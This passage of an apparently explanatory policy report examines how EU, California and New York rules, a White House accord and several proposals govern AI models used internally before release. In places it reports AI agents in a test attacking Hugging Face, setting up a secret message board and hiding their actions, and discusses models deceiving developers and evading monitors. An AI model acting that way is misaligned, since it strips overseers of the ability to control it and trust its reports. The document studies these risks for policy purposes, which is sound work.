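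METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In May 2026 it publicly judged Anthropic's evidence about automated research inadequate. Its November finding that Anthropic's research had sped up is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic's chief executive had already said much the same. Ties can also affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and a reader could not detect that from a published report. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

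Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot remove its supervisors after a critical report, because the law put them there. Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI has promised Transluce only six weeks, with the details of a longer assessment in 2027 still to be settled. Either company could end its arrangement after bad findings, though it would probably lose public trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal or other AI legislation, which could take that choice away from the companies.

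## What laws and public pledges require before release

Product law usually applies from the moment a company puts something on sale. Long before releasing a model, an AI developer may have given it to thousands of staff and used it to help develop its successor. Whether outsiders have a legal right to know about this depends on whether the developer's duties begin during training, at the start of internal use or on release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the European Union, California and New York regulate internal use. All three have rules that cover it to some extent, but none requires official approval before a developer uses or releases a model.

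### A model used internally for three months

Suppose an American company with revenue of 2 billion dollars a year and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff begin using the model on 1 March 2027, and the company starts selling it in America and Europe on 1 June.

The developer's first duty under the EU's AI Act is to notify the European Commission. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must give notice within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. In a 90-day run at constant speed, this model would cross the threshold on the fifth day, but the company will have planned the run well in advance, so the notice could be due before training starts.

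The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to manage risk over the model's whole life, including before it reaches the market, and to evaluate the model again when its computing power or access to tools changes enough. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

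According to Kwon and Casper, a developer must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the Commission mainly gets the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures, and reports of any serious incidents. From March to May, the Commission might know that the model exists and how the company manages risk in general, but not what this model can do.

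### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

Even those duties may not apply before June. Pistillo treats whether the Act covers internal use as an open question. The answer depends partly on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software that makes it usable.

The Act covers companies that put an AI *system* into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. For *models*, the corresponding provision mentions only placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models under the Act, because staff need tools and connections to company systems to get much work out of them.

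The same recital also supports the opposite reading. It exempts a model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on this exemption, but the Commission could point to the next sentence, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Neither sentence settles the matter, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

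The Act also has two exceptions for research. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exception doesn't cover using AI to speed up the development of commercial models, because that is product research. The second covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The company could plausibly claim this exception in the first days of March, when a few researchers are trying the model out, but the claim would be much weaker by May, when the model is writing production code for the whole company.

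The Act applies to users of AI systems who are based in the EU and, in some cases, to foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. The case for coverage is therefore stronger if the Dublin office uses the model than if only staff in San Francisco do.

The dispute is mostly about timing if the company intends to sell the model in Europe, since it will need the evaluations by June anyway. But if the company never intends to sell the model, as with the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, the dispute is about whether the duties apply at all.

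### California's rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties on internal use apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, like the one in the 230,000-copy example, would be over the EU's threshold but well under California's.

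A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

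If the company reports at the end of each calendar quarter, it will send a summary on 31 March, after 30 days of internal use. The next is due on 30 June, four weeks after release. The office could therefore receive only one summary before release, based on the first month of internal use.

A period of internal use shorter than the interval between reporting dates might not contain one. Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its limited release. If reporting dates come every 91 days and are unrelated to the company's plans for its models, the chance that one falls within a given 42 days is 42/91, or 46%.

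SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, which means making the model available to a third party. A limited release to chosen customers counts as deployment, even if the developer keeps the weights and decides what the customers may do. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of the weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception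 shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. It injured nobody, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computers. But the agents also set up a secret message board and, according to Manning, hid what they had done, and OpenAI had asked for neither. A regulator could argue that this was deception outside the purpose of the test, and OpenAI could reply that it did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. If a thief copied an unreleased model but hurt nobody with it, the theft would probably not be reportable.

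The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tunes chips and notices a problem may not be covered. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on the company's response.

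The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

### New York's rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same thresholds and almost identical provisions on frameworks and quarterly summaries.

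New York's law differs from California's in some ways. Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew the registration every two years. They have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection like California's. The law also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The company in the example has an office there, but a rival that kept its unreleased model in other states might avoid the law until release.

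| Stage | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Notify the Commission | Have a framework in place | Register, and have a framework in place |
| Start of internal use, 1 March | Manage systemic risk, if the Act covers internal use | Review the risks before "extensive" use | Same as California |
| Internal use, March to May | Report serious incidents, if covered | Send one quarterly summary; report critical incidents within 15 days | Send one quarterly summary; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
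| Public release, 1 June | Send the Commission a detailed report on the model | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model |

### Three gaps, and what changed in 2026

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these rules that may leave internal models uncovered. Little has happened since their paper came out in January to close the first two.

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. Suppose a dozen researchers run 11,500 copies of a new model day and night, while most of the company doesn't know it exists. That use is extensive if measured by the work done, but not by the number of staff involved. A federal proposal from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would forbid developers to deploy a model without following its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not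 cover a model used only internally.

The federal review scheme created in 2026 also depends on release. In June, President Donald Trump signed an order for a voluntary government review of the most advanced systems, Newsday (2026) reported. The government would vet their national security risks for up to a month before public release. The leading companies agreed to the resulting framework in August. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. In the example, a one-month review would begin around 1 May, two months after staff started using the model.

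An assessment of an internal model can go out of date quickly, because the model has no customers who need it to stay the same and the developer can change it every day. A company might let its model read all its code in March, start training runs in April, and direct other agents in May. Each step may look minor, but by then the model could do far more damage than the one the company assessed in February. Both state laws let the developer decide which changes are big enough to disclose. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when the old safety case no longer holds, but the developer also decides when that has happened.

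A single check can miss serious faults, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did. But none of the public rules adopted in 2026 requires another assessment each time a model gets new permissions.

**Dependence on what the developer discloses.** Regulators learn about a public model from users, researchers, journalists and rivals, but they learn about an internal one mostly from its developer. The two state laws require only summaries of the developer's assessments, not the underlying test data or incident logs, and give officials no independent way to check the summaries. Under the federal proposal, the Department of Energy could demand a model's code, training data and weights, but it would first have to know that the model existed. For example, nobody outside OpenAI had seen the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors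 on site, and drug companies must submit their plans before they test a drug on people.

This third gap has narrowed somewhat. Officials will be able to use New York's register to see which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can check some of what the developers report, but they work there by invitation, and neither state can rely on them to fill in what a summary omits.

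### What a useful report on internal use contains

A quarterly summary could satisfy the law and still give a regulator very little information. For example, a company could write only, "We assessed the risk of loss of control and judged it to be low." To judge whether that conclusion is reasonable, the regulator would need to know at least what the model can do, what the company lets it do, and who would notice if it did something it wasn't allowed to do.

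METR's division of the evidence into means, motive and opportunity would make a good outline for a report. The section on means would compare the internal model with the best public one and give the date of each test and the model version tested, since a result from an early checkpoint may no longer apply. The section on motive would cover the times when the model cheated, deceived staff or exceeded its instructions, including near misses. The section on opportunity would list the model's permissions, the safeguards around it, and which of those safeguards the company switches off for tests.

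Absolute numbers are more useful here than percentages. A company might truthfully report that it monitors 99% of its running copies. If it has 11,500 copies, the 115 unmonitored ones write about 500 million tokens a day at 50 tokens a second each. The regulator would also want to know what those 115 were doing, because copies that answer questions about office supplies need much less attention than copies that can change training code.

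The timing of a report matters as much as its content, because a report may cover an older model than the one staff are using, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. If companies had to report before giving a much more capable model to most of their staff, and again before giving it important new permissions, regulators would be less likely to read about an outdated model. This would take developers some time and require a definition of "much more capable", which companies would be tempted to interpret narrowly.

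Reports can also disclose too much. Details of a company's defences help thieves, and details of its training methods help rivals. A list of software flaws that a model has found is dangerous until the vendors fix them. Developers train models on public text, so a published account of what a monitor misses could help a later model evade that monitor. A company that expects news coverage of every near miss also has a reason to stop looking for them.

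The usual answer is to give the regulator more than the public:

| Information | For the regulator | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and abilities of the model | Test results by version and date | Whether it is substantially ahead of public models |
| Uses and permissions | Full list, with numbers of copies | Main types of use |
| Monitoring | Coverage and known blind spots | Whether an outsider has checked it |
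| Incidents | Records of each serious case | What happened, once others are no longer at risk |
| Omissions | What the company left out, and why | The same, in general terms |

California's law keeps the quarterly summaries confidential. A developer may cut trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

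Confidential reporting has its own risks. An agency that holds every leading developer's secrets is an attractive target, and governments leak too, as xAI found in 2025. Because the reports are secret, nobody outside the agency can correct it if it misreads one. The extra detail will do little good unless the agency has staff who can understand the evidence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

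The accord has four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't break into other systems.
- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
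- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

On paper, the accord goes further than the state laws in two respects. It applies during training, so no one has to decide when internal use becomes "extensive", and it calls for an outside check on the company's own account. The board committee could also be useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, warnings like those should reach the committee if the people who run the controls pass them on.

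The accord carries no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that failed to appoint an auditor would break a promise to the president, which might embarrass or even harm it, but no regulator could fine it for that. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help decide what counts as a good audit of their own work. Some developers, such as Moonshot AI, didn't sign the accord.

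Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. The text is consistent with both views, because it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, a government that wants to stop a model quickly has to use powers written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with its export-control directive in June.

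### Bills in Congress and a British proposal

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make reviews of advanced models mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Cruz's objection doesn't show how an ordinary vote would have gone. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

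Other efforts were also struggling. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections. At the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

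A new federal law could also weaken oversight of internal models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. It would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. An earlier House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress overrode the California and New York laws without enacting anything similar, the company in the example would no longer have to send anyone a quarterly summary. A federal power to block releases would not replace those summaries, because officials would hear of a model only when its developer was ready to sell it.

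On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The compact is still a proposal. Its disclosure section could help when a developer runs a model in one country and the people at risk live in another, but only if governments agree that it covers unreleased models.

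## Proposals to shorten, lengthen or open the period

The EU, California and New York laws mostly require developers to describe how they manage unreleased models. None sets a deadline for releasing a model, or a minimum wait before the developer can use it to work on the next one. Five proposals go further. A developer could release each model before using it for AI research, wait before using it for research, keep its strongest models to itself, publish the weights, or stop development. Much of the recent argument is a reply to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November.

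### Release before research

Patel would forbid a company to use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a more capable AI system is the most dangerous job anyone can give a model.
2. Every problem that a company must solve before releasing a model is also one that it must solve before trusting the model with that job.
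3. A model that isn't safe enough for the public is therefore not safe enough to build its successor.
4. Public use helps researchers find and fix faults, and shows voters and governments how capable AI has become.

Patel also expects the rule to keep power from concentrating in the leading company and to ease the race between companies. A company could still withhold a model permanently, or until it had built safeguards, as long as it didn't use the model to develop a successor. In Patel's example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for AI research only if the public also had Fable, the version with stronger safeguards.

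The rule is strict when applied to real dates. Fable 5 became public on 9 June 2026. If Fable 5 counts as the public version of Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview could not have helped with its successor until 7 September, even ignoring the weeks when the government suspended Fable 5, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then.

Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research, with no waiting period after release. The public would then have access to every model used for AI research, instead of only models that trail the best internal one by about 5 points on average. Brinton accepts that this would not slow development enough by itself, but thinks it would preserve the companies' revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China.

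Lifland reaches a similar position because he worries that delaying release alone widens the private lead. In *Beware delaying public deployment* he is wary of any rule that applies mainly at release, including parts of the EU and California laws. He has the same doubt about making companies liable for harm, since internal use seldom harms anyone directly. In a footnote he goes nearly as far as Patel, at least for models that can almost automate AI research, which he says companies should release before using them for that research. He also accepts that delaying release may be a useful step towards slowing internal use, but he wants people who support delay for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

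The obvious objection to releasing models sooner is that people could use them to attack hospitals or make a virus. Lifland thinks the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos is quite low. For stronger models, he expects delay to reduce misuse in the short term, with unclear effects over the next few years. In the long run, he thinks delay probably makes things worse, because a society that has seen only weak models is badly prepared for a sudden jump in capability. The effect of delay may also depend on the type of attack. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders.

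Release also helps rivals, who can use the model in their own AI research or train their models on its answers. Lifland guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research. Anthropic has tried this with Fable 5, and safety researchers discuss the side effects in the online post *Model access for third-parties* and its comments. A METR employee wrote there that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI does AI research. Someone from Apollo Research said that Apollo had no access to Fable without the safeguards.

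Refusals also weaken Patel's case. If the public version refuses to do AI research, its users can't see how the model behaves when doing it, which is the behaviour the rule is supposed to make safe. Ninety days of public use might still reveal lying or rule-breaking in long coding tasks, and a model that cheats there will probably cheat in research too. But someone with fuller access would have to test the research behaviour itself.

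Enforcement would be difficult. Anyone can check a release date, but few outsiders can see which model wrote a piece of training code. A company could also release a model at a price that hardly anyone would pay. Another difficulty is that developers improve their models in small steps. Two of Anthropic's internal models in METR's chart were only 1.6 to 1.7 points better than public models of the same date. If every such step restarted the 90 days, a company could do research only with models at least three months old. If small steps were exempt, a company could combine many of them into a large improvement. A regulator could set a threshold in points, but the uncertainty in a single model's score may be larger than the threshold.

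### A waiting period

Amodei wants federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details and responds to them. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training or internal use as well as release, as long as it followed a defined procedure.

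The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. At one end of the spectrum Amodei describes, companies use AI for small jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human taking part or understanding the process. To stay clear of that extreme, he proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not be used to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

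The case for a wait assumes less than Patel's does. It assumes only that a new model has faults its developer hasn't found, that time and ordinary use will reveal some of them, and that a fault does more damage in AI research than elsewhere because the model's successor may inherit it. Mythos Preview, for example, passed a 24-hour review and then caused a few dozen significant incidents in internal use.

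How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the successor needs R days of research at the old pace, and the new model makes research s times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes R/s days. With a wait of w days, shorter than R, it takes w + (R − w)/s. The difference is

w(1 − 1/s).

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the successor by 45 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 7. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the delays are 81 days and almost 13. The same legal wait therefore causes a longer delay as AI gets better at research, though the delay for each model is never longer than the wait itself.

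Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, repeated over several generations of models, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. He calls the wait a good first step and would make it longer.

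Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve the capabilities of future models. The restriction covers only this research, so staff can use a new model for safety and security work from the first day, and presumably for ordinary business too. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

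Critics find 14 days far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new promise to slowing to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less critical. He thinks a 14-day wait throughout that period would postpone his two milestones by about two and four weeks, and that practising the method is also useful in itself. In his model, the six-week delay to pre-training gains only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued meanwhile.

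Read literally, Anthropic's promise would also not cover unfinished checkpoints, because it counts from the end of training. Such checkpoints can already do useful work, as the early version of Kimi K3 did.

A second complaint is that the wait is voluntary. A simple calculation helps explain why Anthropic might wait 14 days alone yet want the law to impose 60 to 90 on everyone. Suppose Anthropic leads a rival by 90 days, the rival doesn't wait, and each company's new models double its research speed. A 14-day wait would then shorten Anthropic's lead by a week per generation of models, so the rival would catch up after about a dozen generations. A 90-day wait would use up the lead in two generations. Anthropic also has shareholders now, and only its own promise stops it from shortening the wait when a rival draws level.

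Patel likes the waiting period but objects that it could pass without the public ever having access to the model. A company could leave its model idle for 90 days, learn little, and then start the research in private. Patel therefore presents his rule as an amendment to Amodei's. The two rules are compatible because both forbid the same use of the model and differ over what has to happen first.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

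The opposite of release is to reserve frontier models for internal use, an option that Mills found staff debating at Anthropic and OpenAI. The misuse case for it can be put as follows:

1. Someone will eventually get past any safeguard on a public model.
2. Among hundreds of millions of users, a few want to do great harm.
3. For some weapons, one success would outweigh most of the benefits of release.
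4. A company can vet and watch a few thousand employees much more closely than the public.

Suppose that one person in ten million would use a model to attempt mass murder, and that each of them has a 1% chance of success. A service with 200 million users would have 20 such people, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A company with 3,000 employees would have only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of employing even one such person, before any vetting. All these numbers are guesses, but users so outnumber employees that the risk from users would still be greater even if the guesses were quite far off.

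Anthropic has taken two steps in this direction, though neither was a decision to keep a model private permanently. Its chief executive defended the company's record in October by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The company has since paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

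Patel replies that a model too risky to release to the public is also too risky to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can hardly be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. The successor would also have every capability that made the current model frightening, and more.

This reply is convincing when the danger comes from the model, but less so when it comes from the user. A model that deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment is at least as dangerous inside an AI company as outside it. But if a model does exactly what people tell it and can design a virus, releasing it could be disastrous, while 50 vetted researchers could use it to improve training code without anyone making a virus. The second premise of Patel's argument is therefore too strong, because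 a company has to defend a public model against millions of strangers and an internal one against far fewer people. Internal use would still carry risk, since those 50 people would have a very powerful tool and few outside witnesses. People who write about AI-enabled coups worry about this situation. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases.

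Lifland considers a milder form of secrecy, in which companies never release a model that advances the state of the art, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. He thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near future. But it would be very expensive and require great discipline. If a much stronger model became public anyway, people would have no experience with anything like it.

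A middle course is to share internal models with selected outsiders. *Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers, auditors, academics and people building defences should get roughly the same models as a company's own staff. It uses forecasts from the AI Futures Project to show how a fixed delay could become more costly:

| Date in the forecast | Software research speed-up from the best internal model | From a model three months older | From a model six months older |
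|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

According to the post, the table probably exaggerates what outsiders would lose, since AI helps less with much of their work than with software. The figures also come from a forecast of an extremely fast takeoff, and a three-month delay would matter much less in a slower one. But the argument requires only that progress accelerate. In the forecast, an outside group studying a model's dangers in June 2028 would be at a modest disadvantage, and by the following May the company would be learning twenty times as fast as the group.

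One commenter argued that giving outsiders access need not add much risk if there are, say, a fifth as many of them as there are employees with access. Companies will want tools that are safe even in an untrustworthy employee's hands, and they could give outsiders the same tools. Lifland thinks limited access misses most of the benefit of release, because it does little to show the public what AI can do. It also lets the company, or a government, choose who gets access.

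### Publishing the weights

*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two open letters from the summer of 2026 that pointed in nearly opposite directions. One stressed the importance of open-weight models, and the other called for control over the pace of AI development. Supporters of open weights want people to be able to hold the weights themselves, because a company can withdraw a service, raise its price or change the model overnight, and a government can order the company to stop, as happened with Fable 5. Someone who holds the weights can keep running the same model, study its internal workings and adapt it. If many people hold them, no single company or official can decide who benefits from AI.

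Competition is also a practical reason to release models openly. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can run and customise themselves. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a safe harbour, a form of legal protection, to encourage American alternatives. American supporters of open release would prefer that people who are going to build on open models anyway use American ones.

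The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that publication is irreversible, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A public service could refuse to help with a cyberattack or with frontier AI research, but users can retrain a published model to remove such refusals. Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models shows the limits of relying on safeguards that developers control.

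Supporters can reply that another developer will soon publish something similar, so holding back only delays access by months. Whether that is true depends largely on China. Webster points out that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability", and that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. If China restricted its strongest models, the supporters' argument would be much weaker. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are an obvious place to apply them, since one replica of K3 needs 16 B200s.

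The same requirement limits how far open weights spread power. A university with 16 B200s could run one replica of a model like K3, while a large developer could run thousands. Publishing the weights ends the company's exclusive control of them, but the company keeps most of its advantage in research that needs thousands of copies. A promise to publish eventually also doesn't limit what the developer does beforehand. Publication could affect the successor only if it came before the research, as in Patel's rule.

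### Stopping first

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think none of these measures goes far enough on its own. Their case depends on time:

1. Learning to make superintelligent AI safe, with high confidence, will probably take many years.
2. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so an American slowdown can't provide the time.
3. A long enough slowdown therefore requires an agreement with China.
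4. Pausing AI research now would give negotiators time and show China that the United States is serious.

If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down by other means.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits are partly personal for him, and he mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the same essay, he argues for slowing progress enough for risk prevention to keep up.

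The worry about China is a stronger objection to a permanent American halt than to Lifland's plan, which allows for the possibility that talks fail. But failed talks would still use up some of the lead. If the lead were eight months and the talks took six while Chinese developers kept working, only two months would remain. Lifland would accept that loss because he thinks even eight months isn't nearly enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", so he sees more to lose from a shorter lead.

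In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. He also criticises Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, since a company that races to set an example encourages others to race. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That makes a longer slowdown look more feasible, though still far short of the many years that Lifland wants.

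A company can pause for a while, as OpenAI did when it stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days in September. It is harder to make every serious competitor stop and to check that they have. A halt also doesn't settle what to do with unreleased models that already exist. Lifland observes that if a model would be unacceptably dangerous both inside and outside the company, it may have been too dangerous to train, because someone could steal it or it could persuade people to deploy it. By the time a company debates whether to keep such a model internal, it has already taken that risk.

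### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that is excellent at both cyberattacks and AI research. The developer needs 60 days to build safeguards for public release. Developing the model's successor takes 180 days of research with the company's older models, or 90 with the new one. For simplicity, assume that any publication of weights also happens on day 60 and that a halt takes effect on day 0.

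| Rule | Public access | Model begins AI research | Successor ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| Patel's 90 days of public release | Day 60 | Day 150 | Day 165 |
| Brinton's release before research | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Day 60, if the company chooses | Day 60 to 90 | Day 120 to 135 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Day 60, if the company chooses | Day 14 | Day 97 |
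| Internal use only | Never | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| Open weights | Day 60, without lasting safeguards | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| Halt | Depends on the terms | After the halt | After the halt |

Patel's rule delays the successor by 75 days, the most of any rule short of a halt. Part of the delay comes from requiring the developer to finish the safeguards first, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to cut that work short. During the 60 days, the company could give the model to software makers and hospitals in a limited release, as in Project Glasswing, and a defender that needed 45 days for repairs could finish before attackers had access.

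Under a waiting period, the model could start looking for software flaws on day 0, since security work is exempt. But a model that is good at cyberattack will be asked to find weaknesses in the company's own training systems, and it must be able to enter those systems to find them. If the model were untrustworthy, the exemption would give it much of the access that the waiting period was meant to prevent.

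Restricting a model to internal use gives the best protection against strangers with bad intentions, but none against a faulty successor, which arrives on day 90 as it would without a rule. Outside defenders who aren't chosen customers also lack access. If open-weight developers match the model nine months later, those defenders will have no experience with such a model when attackers get one.

Releasing the weights on day 60 gives every defender and every attacker the model at the same time. Rivals can also start using it for their own research, which shrinks the developer's lead but speeds up the field as a whole. This might be a good trade for a model whose main strength was tutoring or translation. But if the model can break into computers, a defender who needs 45 days to make repairs would be exposed for that whole time, unless the developer had warned them earlier.

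While a halt lasts, the company can't develop a successor. The halt doesn't remove the risk from the current model's hacking skill, because the weights already exist and someone may steal them. The company would also still have to decide who could use the model, so the other proposals would still matter during the halt.

### The facts in dispute

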